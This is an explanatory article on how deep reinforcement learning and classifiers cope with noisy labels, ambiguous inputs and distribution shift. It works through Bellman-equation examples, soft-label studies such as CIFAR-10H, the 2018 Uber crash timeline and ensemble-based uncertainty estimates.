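# Deep reinforcement learning with noisy, ambiguous and unfamiliar data

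## How deep reinforcement learning works and where its data can go wrong

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to choose actions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers use it to play video games, control robots and train language models. It combines two older methods, neural networks and reinforcement learning. The neural network turns raw input, such as a camera image, into information that can be used to make decisions, while reinforcement learning supplies the goal and a way of getting better at reaching it. Textbooks usually assume that the inputs and rewards are correct and that the world stays as it was during training, but these assumptions often fail outside the laboratory.

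### Neural networks as classifiers

Suppose a small robot delivers parcels along city pavements. Its camera produces an image, represented as a long list of numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer of a neural network multiplies these numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the outcome to the next layer, which does the same. The values in between are the network's internal features, and they are continuous. A feature that responds to kerb edges may have a value of 0.2 or 0.71, and it changes gradually as the image changes.

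Categories appear only at the end. The last layer gives one score $z_i$ for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the scores for pavement, road and grass are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, softmax gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The outputs add up to one whatever the picture shows, so softmax would split that total among pavement, road and grass even for a photograph of a swimming pool.

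To train the network, people first label a large set of photographs. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the labelled class. The training program calculates how this error changes with each weight and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. In the example, the label "pavement" produces an error of 0.42 and the label "road" an error of 1.42. So if someone mistakenly labels pavement as "road", the wrong label changes the weights more than the correct one would have.

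### What reinforcement learning adds

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards, which are often delayed, instead of the correct answers that a classifier gets for its training examples, and its actions affect what it encounters next. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as $(S, A, R, T, p)$. $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions the agent can take. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step, and $p$ gives the probabilities of the starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, so if a robot's speed affects where it will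 be a second later, the state has to include its speed.

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows that policy. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of its successors:

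$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\bigr]$$

A state's value is the average reward from the next step plus the discounted average value of the state that follows. For the best possible policy, we take the maximum over actions instead of the average.

Two states are enough to see it work. Let the delivery robot be either moving or stuck, with $\gamma$ = 0.9. While moving it can go slowly, which earns 1 and never gets it stuck, or fast, which earns 2 but leaves it stuck one time in ten. Once stuck, it waits for a worker to free it, at a cost of 5, and is moving again on the next step. Always going slowly gives V(moving) = 1 + 0.9 V(moving), so V(moving) is 10. Always going fast gives a pair of equations:

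- V(moving) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(moving) + 0.1 V(stuck)]
- V(stuck) = −5 + 0.9 V(moving)

The equations give values of about 14.2 for moving and 7.8 for stuck, so the robot should go fast. If wet leaves raise the chance of getting stuck from 10 to 20 per cent, the value of always going fast falls to 9.3, while the value of going slowly stays at 10. The old policy is now the worse one, although the camera and the rewards are as good as before and only a transition probability has changed. The two policies are equally good when the chance of getting stuck is about 18.5 per cent.

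### A network in place of a table

With two states, a computer can keep a table. Q-learning, a standard method, stores an action value $Q(s, a)$ for each pair of state $s$ and action $a$, which is the expected return from taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards. *A review on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Mechanics* (2019) describes the classical version, in which the table starts with random entries and the agent corrects them as it explores, until they satisfy the Bellman equation.

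A table is unworkable when the robot's input comes from a camera. An image of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours holds 49,152 numbers, and the robot will hardly ever see exactly the same image twice. Deep reinforcement learning therefore still uses the Bellman equation but, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, replaces the exact table with a neural network and samples of experience. The network takes in the image and returns an estimate $Q(s, a; \theta)$ for each action, where $\theta$ stands for all its weights. It can instead return a score for each action, which softmax turns into probabilities, so that the weights determine the policy itself, as *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) describes. Either way, the agent can act in a scene it has never seen, because similar images tend to get similar outputs. However, each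 weight is used for many scenes, so a correction for one scene shifts the estimates for others.

Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built a robot that watches an Atari video game through a camera and moves a real joystick. Its network receives the camera frame, blended with recent frames, and a summary of the robot's latest actions. The robot mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, but one time in 64 it picks at random to keep trying alternatives. It learned all six games the researchers gave it, in sessions of five and a half hours, with no human intervention.

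Language models can learn in the same way. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes an answer, an automatic checker scores it, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced RLVR as the final training stage of an open family of models. RLVR suits mathematics and programming, where a program can test an answer. Subjective tasks still need human judgements (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Checkers sometimes reject correct answers and accept wrong ones, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models both kinds of error.

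### One training step of a delivery robot

The robot stands at a dropped kerb with a parcel. Its vision network, which the makers trained on labelled photographs, returns 0.66 for pavement. Those labels may already be faulty. One annotator marked dropped kerbs as pavement, another marked them as road, and a third clicked the wrong button. The wrong click was a mistake with a right answer, but the disagreement between the other two annotators may not have one, because a dropped kerb is partly pavement and partly road.

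The observation can be wrong or incomplete even if the labels are perfect. Mud on the lens darkens the picture, and a parked van hides a cyclist even when the lens is clean. Kirk and colleagues represent the difference between state and observation by adding a function that maps each state to what the agent observes, which makes the process partially observable. The agent can then keep a belief state, a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

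Suppose the network estimates 4.0 for rolling forward and 3.5 for waiting, and the robot rolls. During the transition to the next state, the wheels may slip, and the street keeps changing while the computer works. Javed and colleagues measured about 165 milliseconds between a change on the screen and the joystick's response in their Atari robot, not counting the time a network needs to choose an action. Simulated benchmarks usually pause until the agent acts, so a policy trained in one may never have encountered such a delay.

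The robot reaches the far side and receives a reward of 1 for progress. In the new picture the best action has an estimated value of 5.0. Q-learning builds its training target from these two numbers, using the formula $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta)$ that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives:

1 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.5

The old estimate was 4.0, so the training program changes the weights to bring it closer to 5.5. In a table, with a step size of 0.1, the entry would become 4.15. If the position sensor had missed the crossing and the reward had come in as 0, the target would have been 4.5. If the reward was right but mud led the network to value the new scene at 2.0, the target would be 2.8, and the update would lower the estimate even though the move was good. The targets come partly from the network's own estimates rather than from human labels, so one bad reading can spread to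 the values of the states that lead up to it.

Even when every number in that step is correct, the robot may still fail if the conditions where it is used differ from those where it was trained. For example, its makers might train it in a dry city in June and send it out in November.

The harm a fault does depends heavily on where it enters. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this on language agents, which are language models that call software tools. They disturbed 199 tasks in 22 ways and ran 21 models on them. Typos and paraphrases, which affect the observation, cut accuracy by less than 5 per cent. Errors such as a time-out on the first tool call, which affect the transition, cut it by roughly 30 per cent. Misleading information about the tools cut it by roughly 40 per cent. The researchers class this last group as "reward", by which they mean text that steers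 the choice between tools, such as an advertised response time, and not the reward signal used in training. The ranking may not hold for robots, because language models train on text full of typos, while a robot's network may have had no comparable training on images taken through muddy lenses.

The faults also interact. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Non-Stationary Systems* treats noisy and partial observation, scarce or unbalanced data, and changing dynamics as closely linked, because limits on what an agent observes affect how efficiently it learns and how safely it acts.

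### Brittle policies

A policy is brittle if it performs well on average but fails badly after a small or ordinary change. In an early example, *Surprising Negative Results for Generative Adversarial Tree Search* (2018) tested an agent trained on Pong, the table-tennis video game, against an opponent whose paddle was half the usual size, which makes the game much easier. The agent scored −21, the worst possible result, and needed about five million steps to adapt, as many as it takes to master the original game. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) found similarly poor results in Breakout, another Atari game, where a trained agent never scored more than 3 points on altered versions.

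Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, attribute the Pong failures to a shortcut. The opponent's paddle follows the ball by a fixed rule, so its height indicates the ball's height, and agents learn to rely on the paddle. They play worse when the opponent is hidden or moves differently.

The researchers altered each of 15 Atari games in a way they expected people to handle easily. People practiced the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, while the agents trained on it for 200 million frames. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the training method that held up best among the deep agents, lost more than half its performance in 10. Since people mostly improved, a harder task cannot explain the drop, which is good evidence that the agents had not learned the same game a person learns.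 The results are weak evidence of how common such drops are, because the researchers picked variations on which most agents were already doing badly. Over a broader set of variations, IMPALA's average stayed above the human reference score.

A smaller change than a new opponent can also reduce performance. Javed and colleagues trained policies for six hours on one joystick robot and then moved them to a second, identically built robot. Performance fell in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but narrowly missed the ball. In the two games where the researchers let learning continue on the second robot, performance improved again.

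*STACHE* (2025) examines an agent in a situation close to the delivery robot's, crossing a small grid towards a goal. From one position, the agent chose to go forward and made the same choice across a set of 16 related situations. From another position, the set contained only 2, and moving the agent by one cell could change its choice to a turn. A turn may be right for the new cell, but it is a mistake if the robot has not moved and only its position reading has changed.

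Ordinary testing tends to miss these problems. Kirk and colleagues observe that much research tests a policy in the exact environment it was trained in, which rewards overfitting and produces policies that do badly when that environment changes even slightly.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

A noisy measurement distorts a correct value, whereas an ambiguous input supports more than one interpretation. Averaging many measurements can reduce random noise, but it can't resolve ambiguity. Under both Knightian and radical uncertainty, the agent lacks trustworthy probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty, the list of possible outcomes is at least complete, and decision theorists can work with a set of probability distributions over them. Under radical uncertainty, the list is incomplete. Distribution shift, which comes in several kinds, is a mismatch between two sets of data, such as training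 and deployment data, and can occur even if every input is clean.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Error added to something that has a correct value | A bathroom scale shows 70.4 kg and a minute later 69.8 kg |
| Ambiguous input | An input that supports more than one reading, even with no recording error | "Meet me at the bank", in a town with a river |
| Knightian uncertainty | Known outcomes, but no single probability distribution that the evidence justifies | A match between two new teams with no record: win, lose or draw, at unknown odds |
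| Radical uncertainty | An incomplete list of possible outcomes or states | A couple planning a 2020 wedding in 2018 allow for rain and a late caterer, but not for a ban on gatherings |
| Distribution shift | A difference between the conditions of training and those of use | Someone who learned to drive in a flat, dry town takes the car over a snowy pass |

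## Inputs that fall between categories

The two annotators who disagreed about the delivery robot's dropped kerb had looked at the same clear photograph. The training data for most classifiers doesn't show such disagreements, because someone settles them beforehand and gives every image exactly one label. The amount of harm this does depends on why the image was hard to label.

### Obscured, ambiguous and vague

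Suppose someone writes a 7 and photographs it out of focus. The label "1" is wrong, even if it looks reasonable, because the writer meant a 7. A sharper photograph would show which digit it is.

Some people may call the animal in a small photograph a cat and others a dog. Both answers are defensible, even though the camera worked properly. A larger photograph might reveal the animal's species, so the line between an ambiguous picture and a blurred one isn't always sharp. The distinction is clearer in text, where readers can disagree about whether "I had expected this by Monday" is polite, and a better copy of the email wouldn't settle the disagreement.

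A colour between red and orange raises a different problem. Two people can see it perfectly, agree on its exact wavelength and still disagree about whether to call it red, because the word has no exact boundary. Philosophers call this vagueness. On most accounts no hidden fact settles the matter, although epistemicists hold that a sharp boundary exists and that nobody can know where it is. The dropped kerb is mostly a vague case, because its height and slope are easy to see and the word "pavement" stops applying somewhere along it.

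A classifier might return 0.6 for any of these examples, but the number would not always mean the same thing. A probability of 0.6 for "cat" means that about 60 per cent of such pictures would turn out to show cats, though each animal either is a cat or is not. Fuzzy logic, a system for reasoning with partial truth, uses degrees of membership instead. A colour with a membership of 0.6 in "red" is always red to that degree, and there is no further fact to find out.

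Probabilities and fuzzy memberships also follow different rules. The probability that an animal is both a cat and not a cat is zero. In standard fuzzy logic, a reddish orange with a membership of 0.6 in "red" has a membership of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 in "not red". Its membership in "red and not red" is the smaller of the two values, 0.4, which is reasonable for such a color. Memberships in different classes need not add up to one, whereas softmax outputs always do.

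The difference affects what the robot should do next. If the surface ahead is pavement with probability 0.6 and road with probability 0.4, the robot doesn't know which it is, so it should slow down or look again. If the surface is a ramp that is pavement to degree 0.6, a second look won't help, and the robot should drive in a way that suits a ramp.

### Six votes for cat and four for dog

Suppose ten annotators label a photograph of an animal, and six choose "cat" while four choose "dog". Datasets usually store the majority vote as a one-hot label, which puts 1 on "cat" and 0 on everything else. A soft label keeps the split, with 0.6 on "cat" and 0.4 on "dog".

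With a soft label, the training error is the average of the negative logarithms of the network's probabilities, weighted by the votes, and its name is cross-entropy. If the network gives "cat" a probability of $q$ and "dog" the rest, then

$$L(q) = -0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1-q)$$

To find the lowest point, we set the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{dL}{dq} = -\frac{0.6}{q} + \frac{0.4}{1-q} = 0$$

This gives 0.6(1 − q) = 0.4q, so q = 0.6. The second derivative is positive everywhere, so this is the minimum, where the loss is 0.673 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An output of 0.99 and 0.01 gives a loss of 0.6 × 0.010 + 0.4 × 4.605 = 1.848 nats, nearly all of it from the four votes for "dog".

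Using the majority label as the target reverses the ranking of the two outputs. The loss is then −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives to that label, so an output of 0.6 has a loss of 0.511 and an output of 0.99 has a loss of 0.010. Because the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, training pushes the network towards certainty about a picture even though four people in ten rejected that label.

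Taking a majority vote discards the information. If the training set instead contained the photograph ten times, with six one-hot labels for "cat" and four for "dog", the average loss would be exactly L(q) again. A network can also learn some of the uncertainty from other images. When similar photographs have opposite majority labels, an intermediate output is the best compromise, unless the network is large enough to memorise each photograph.

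### CIFAR-10H

Research on soft labels for photographs goes back largely to CIFAR-10H, a dataset introduced by Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. It covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog, ship and truck. The researchers paid 2,571 people on Amazon's crowdworking site $1.50 each to spend about 15 minutes sorting 200 images. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers removed the 14 people who scored below 75 per cent on these checks. That left 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image.

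The researchers wanted low-resolution images because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects. Much of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H would therefore disappear at higher resolution, so many of its images are more like the blurred digit than the email.

They then trained eight types of image network on 9,000 of the images at a time, once with the human distributions and once with the original single labels. On 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images, training with the human distributions raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent. The researchers also built a harder test from another photograph collection, counting gazelles as deer and zebras as horses. Accuracy on this test rose from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent.

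The probabilities improved much more than the accuracy. Cross-entropy fell from 0.7 to 0.5 on the CIFAR-10 images and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the harder test. Networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. We would expect these changes in confidence to have less effect on accuracy, since outputs of 0.6 and 0.99 for "cat" count as the same answer when we measure it.

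Any softening of the labels might have had this effect, so Peterson and colleagues compared several kinds. They took networks trained on ordinary labels, trained them further with each kind and measured the loss against human labels for images held back from training. For VGG, an older design, further training on ordinary labels gave a loss of 0.54. Mixup, which blends pairs of images along with their labels, gave 0.47. A soft label shared by a whole category gave 0.42, and the human distribution for each image gave 0.34. One-hot labels drawn at random from the human votes did about as well, at 0.35, which fits the point about repeating the photograph ten times. Measured against the original single labels, the loss was only slightly higher with human soft labels (0.21) than with ordinary ones (0.20).

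### Softer labels or corrected labels

When researchers collect 51 votes per image, they also find errors in the original labels. The accuracy gain from CIFAR-10H may therefore come partly from correcting these errors, which a new majority vote would have done without soft labels.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects. They recruited 480 people to label images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and from a synthetic set in which a network had blended pairs of digits. About six people judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. If each person could choose only one digit, a six-to-four split could come from ten people who were sure but disagreed, or from ten who were all torn between the two digits. In one of the two weighting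 schemes, an annotator who answers "yes" to 1 and "unsure" to 7 contributes 0.67 for the 1 and 0.33 for the 7.

The researchers trained three small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the soft labels. The step from original to majority labels shows what the corrections contribute, and the step from majority to soft labels shows what the softness adds. For LeNet, the most capable of the three networks, the changes in accuracy were as follows, in percentage points:

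| Images | From original to majority labels | From majority to soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, annotators unanimous | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Handwritten, annotators divided | −0.2 | +2.9 |
| Synthetic, annotators unanimous | +14.8 | +4.0 |
| Synthetic, annotators divided | +4.4 | +4.4 |

The handwritten digits already had reliable labels, and the new votes changed only about 3 per cent of them, so nearly all the gain came from making the labels soft. The votes changed about a third of the synthetic digits' labels, and on images where everyone agreed, correcting the labels mattered far more than softening them. CIFAR-10H's gain could have come from either, depending on how many of its original labels were wrong.

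The effect on probabilities was clearer. Pavlovic and colleagues measured it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value. For the overconfident output in the cat example, it is 1.848 − 0.673 = 1.175. On handwritten digits that annotators disagreed on, LeNet's divergence was 1.66 with majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. On digits that all annotators read the same way, it was almost the same, at 0.175 with majority labels and 0.181 with soft labels.

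These accuracy figures treat the annotators' majority as the truth, which is questionable for handwriting. MNIST's labels reflect the digit the writer intended, and the researchers give the example of a digit meant as a 7 that most other people may read as a 1, in which case the majority is wrong. A network trained on the soft label learns how the digit looks to people, which may not be what its users need. The experiment also used only digits and small networks, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to street scenes.

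Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of material in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. In one dataset, 100 annotators judged each of 3,113 sentence pairs, deciding whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Another has 3,700 texts, each rated for politeness by about seven people. For the third, the researchers picked 1,103 CIFAR-10H images to cover all levels of disagreement. They kept large pretrained networks fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, using soft or majority labels. They repeated each final run with ten random seeds.

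Accuracy rose from 51.8 to 55.3 per cent on the sentence pairs and did not change significantly on the other two sets. The KL divergence from the annotators' votes fell by 32 per cent on the photographs, 13 per cent on the sentence pairs and 16 per cent on the politeness ratings. The abstract gives an average fall of 32 per cent, but these figures average to about 20 per cent. The networks' uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the annotators', though still weakly. On the sentence pairs, the correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.28.

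Singh and colleagues conclude that where annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their votes is the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of one. The fall in divergence only weakly supports this, because soft-label training minimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The email example supports it more strongly, because if no single answer is right, a network that returns one with certainty misrepresents how readers judge the email.

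### When disagreement is a mistake

Annotators sometimes disagree only because one of them made a mistake. Suppose everyone recognises a stretch of pavement, but one click in twenty lands on the wrong button. As more people label the image, the soft label for pavement approaches 0.95, so the network is trained to be uncertain about an image that every annotator recognised. A majority vote, by contrast, becomes more reliable with each extra annotator. A large dataset will contain many ambiguous images, for which soft labels work better, and many misclicks, for which majority votes do.

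Annotators can help to separate the cases if they have a way to report trouble. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, add a "can't solve" button, which someone might press for a hopelessly blurred digit. They define ambiguity as the probability that one annotator finds the task unsolvable or, failing that, that a second annotator who can solve it gives a different answer. If $c$ is the share of "can't solve" answers and $p_k$ is the share of class $k$ among the rest, then

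$$\text{ambiguity} = c + (1-c)\Bigl(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\Bigr)$$

For the cat photograph with no "can't solve" answers, this is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48. If half the annotators pressed "can't solve" and the rest split six to four, it would be 0.74. The researchers treat this quantity as aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that more training data would not reduce. The formula still counts a wrong click as disagreement, so it should be used with attention checks.

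With few annotators, the measure comes out too low. Klugmann and Kondermann prove that putting the observed shares into the formula underestimates the true ambiguity on average. When nobody presses "can't solve", the average estimate from $n$ annotators is the true value times (1 − 1/n). For the cat photograph, three annotators give 0.32 on average instead of 0.48, six give 0.40 and ten give 0.43. The average for three is so low because they all agree 28 per cent of the time, and the photograph then looks perfectly clear. Their majority vote is "dog" 35 per cent of the time.

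Multiplying the estimate by n/(n − 1) removes the average error, but three unanimous votes would still give zero. The researchers prefer a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior assumption about the shares and returns a range of plausible ambiguity values. With few votes, the prior strongly influences the range. Their evidence is mathematical proof and numerical examples, so it does not show how well the measure sorts real datasets.

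Paying annotators for CIFAR-10H's 51 votes per image cost roughly $3,900, or 39 cents an image. At that rate, a million images would cost about $386,000, compared with $7,500 for a single label each. Buying single labels for more images is often a better use of the money. Networks like those Peterson and colleagues trained score well above 90 per cent when they learn from CIFAR-10's usual 50,000 images, so training on five times as many images as CIFAR-10H contains improves accuracy far more than collecting 51 votes per image.

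However, a useful soft label may not need 51 votes. Pavlovic and colleagues obtained their gains with about six annotators per image, and Singh and colleagues found a benefit with about seven. Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, consider the case where even a second label is out of reach, for example because the data record an event that happened once. They combine the single label with some information about the other classes:

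soft label = λ × (single label) + (1 − λ) × (distribution over the other classes)

They prove that the error of this soft label splits into two parts. One depends only on how well λ matches the true probability of the labelled class, and the other only on whether the remaining probability goes to the right alternatives.

In the cat example, an annotator who reports "cat, and otherwise dog", with λ at 0.6, reproduces the true split of 0.6 and 0.4 exactly. An annotator who reports only "cat, 60 per cent sure" leaves the other 0.4 to be spread evenly over CIFAR-10's nine other classes, including ships and trucks. The cross-entropy against the true split is 0.67 nats for the first label and 1.55 for the second. Sugiyama and Uchida found in experiments that naming the one or two most likely alternatives could improve accuracy even with the same λ for every image.

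### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle fitted with Uber's own automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data and published a timeline of its classifications in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system used a classifier that fed its output to a planner, not reinforcement learning.

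The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted its path using a typical goal for the class and the object's earlier positions. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. An object in the class "other" had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions.

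| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
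| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the system never predicted that path. Each time it changed her classification, it treated her as a new object with no tracking history, usually a stationary one. When the classification briefly stayed the same, the system assumed that she was travelling along the left lane. Both predictions placed her outside the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, when the system planned to steer around her on the right. At 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible.

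The system then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. At 0.2 seconds before the impact, it sounded an alert and started a plan to slow gradually. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 miles per hour.

By the time the system recognised an emergency, the car was too close to stop at the system's maximum braking. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the collision, and it needed about 27 metres to stop from 43 miles per hour. It had been 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the collision.

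A person pushing a bicycle falls between "pedestrian" and "bicycle", but "vehicle" was wrong, so ambiguity explains only part of the confusion. Soft labels would not have been enough either, because the system did not assign pedestrians a goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It might still have predicted a crossing from the woman's speed if it had classified her as a pedestrian continuously. The more basic fault was that the system's use of position measurements depended on the class. Her successive positions indicated where she was heading, regardless of her assigned class. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

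The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking with more than 4 seconds left, which prevented the collision. Uber ran this test itself. It had also changed several parts of the software, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions.

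## What a network can report about its own uncertainty

A classifier may give "cat" a probability of 0.6 because six in ten people label such pictures "cat", or because its training set held few animals like the one pictured. More training data would remove the second kind of uncertainty, which researchers call epistemic (from the Greek word for knowledge), but not the first, which they call aleatoric (from the Latin word for dice).

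The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea et al., 2024) compares an unfamiliar object in plain view with an object hidden behind something else. A system should ask a person about the unfamiliar object and take a new picture of the hidden one, but it can't tell from a single softmax output which to do. Most methods therefore obtain several predictions for the same input and measure how much they differ.

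### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

The most direct way to get several predictions is to use an ensemble, a group of networks with the same design that are trained separately on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and goes through the data in a different order, so the networks may learn different solutions.

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. With logarithms to base 2 its unit is the bit, and

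$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for an even split between two classes. If $\bar p$ is the average of the predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ of $M$ members, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term, $I$, is the mutual information between the class and the choice of member. It is how much, on average, knowing which member's prediction to use would reduce our uncertainty about the class. It is zero if all members return the same prediction.

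| Members' predictions for two classes | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 100/0, half 0/100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half 90/10, half 60/40 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| All 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When every member of the ensemble returns 50/50, they agree that the picture could be either class, and the formula counts the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric. When half are certain of one class and half of the other, the formula counts the whole bit as epistemic, because the only uncertainty is about which members are right. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, point out that some definitions instead count how many plausible models remain. Under those definitions, the epistemic uncertainty in the second case is close to zero, because only two models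 remain.

When all members return 99/1, both parts are almost zero, which is fine for a clear photograph of pavement. But the members may also return 99/1 for something none of them has met, such as a frozen canal level with the path, and they may be wrong. The method's main failure is that it gives 0.08 bits for the canal as well, because the formula uses only the predictions and not the training data.

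### Dropout and evidential networks

Ten networks take about ten times the computation of one, both in training and in use. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's internal features at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps this switching on after training, so 50 passes over the same image give 50 slightly different predictions, which go into the formula as if they came from 50 separate networks. How much the predictions differ depends partly on the share of features the designer chose to switch off.

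An evidential network needs only one pass to output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible class probabilities. For two classes, the parameters are two positive numbers, roughly counts of evidence. Both (50, 50) and (1, 1) give an average prediction of 50/50. Under (50, 50) the true probability is almost certainly near a half, whereas under (1, 1) every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The entropy formula gives an epistemic part of 0.007 bits for (50, 50) and 0.28 bits for (1, 1).

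The other 0.72 bits of the (1, 1) case count as aleatoric, which is odd, because the network has no evidence that the classes are mixed. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) object to the formula for this reason, among others, in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They argue that averaging the entropies makes sense when the outcomes are known to be equally likely, but much less sense when their probabilities are unknown. They add that mutual information measures how far predictions diverge rather than lack of knowledge.

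Evidential networks are also hard to train well, because each training example has a label but nothing to indicate how sure the network should be of its own probabilities. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Bengs and colleagues that minimising a loss does not reward a network for reporting this second level of uncertainty truthfully.

### Confident agreement on unfamiliar inputs

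Ensemble members may not disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, even though nothing in training made them agree there. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that whether they do needs checking in each case, because the spread of the predictions is calculated without comparing the input to the training inputs. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested image networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that disagreement between members was not a reliable way to detect unfamiliar images. Ensembles still detected them better than single networks did, which the paper attributes to the members making different detection errors that partly cancel out.

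The estimate of epistemic uncertainty can also be low when training data are scarce. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ten networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of various sizes. Above about 1,000 images, more data lowered the estimate, as it should. Below that, the estimate fell as the training set shrank, so it was misleadingly low for the networks trained on the fewest images.

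Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble also tends to shrink as the networks get larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a large network itself works like an ensemble. Its output would then be an average over many parts, which varies less than the parts do, so several large networks would agree closely even on inputs they have learned little about.

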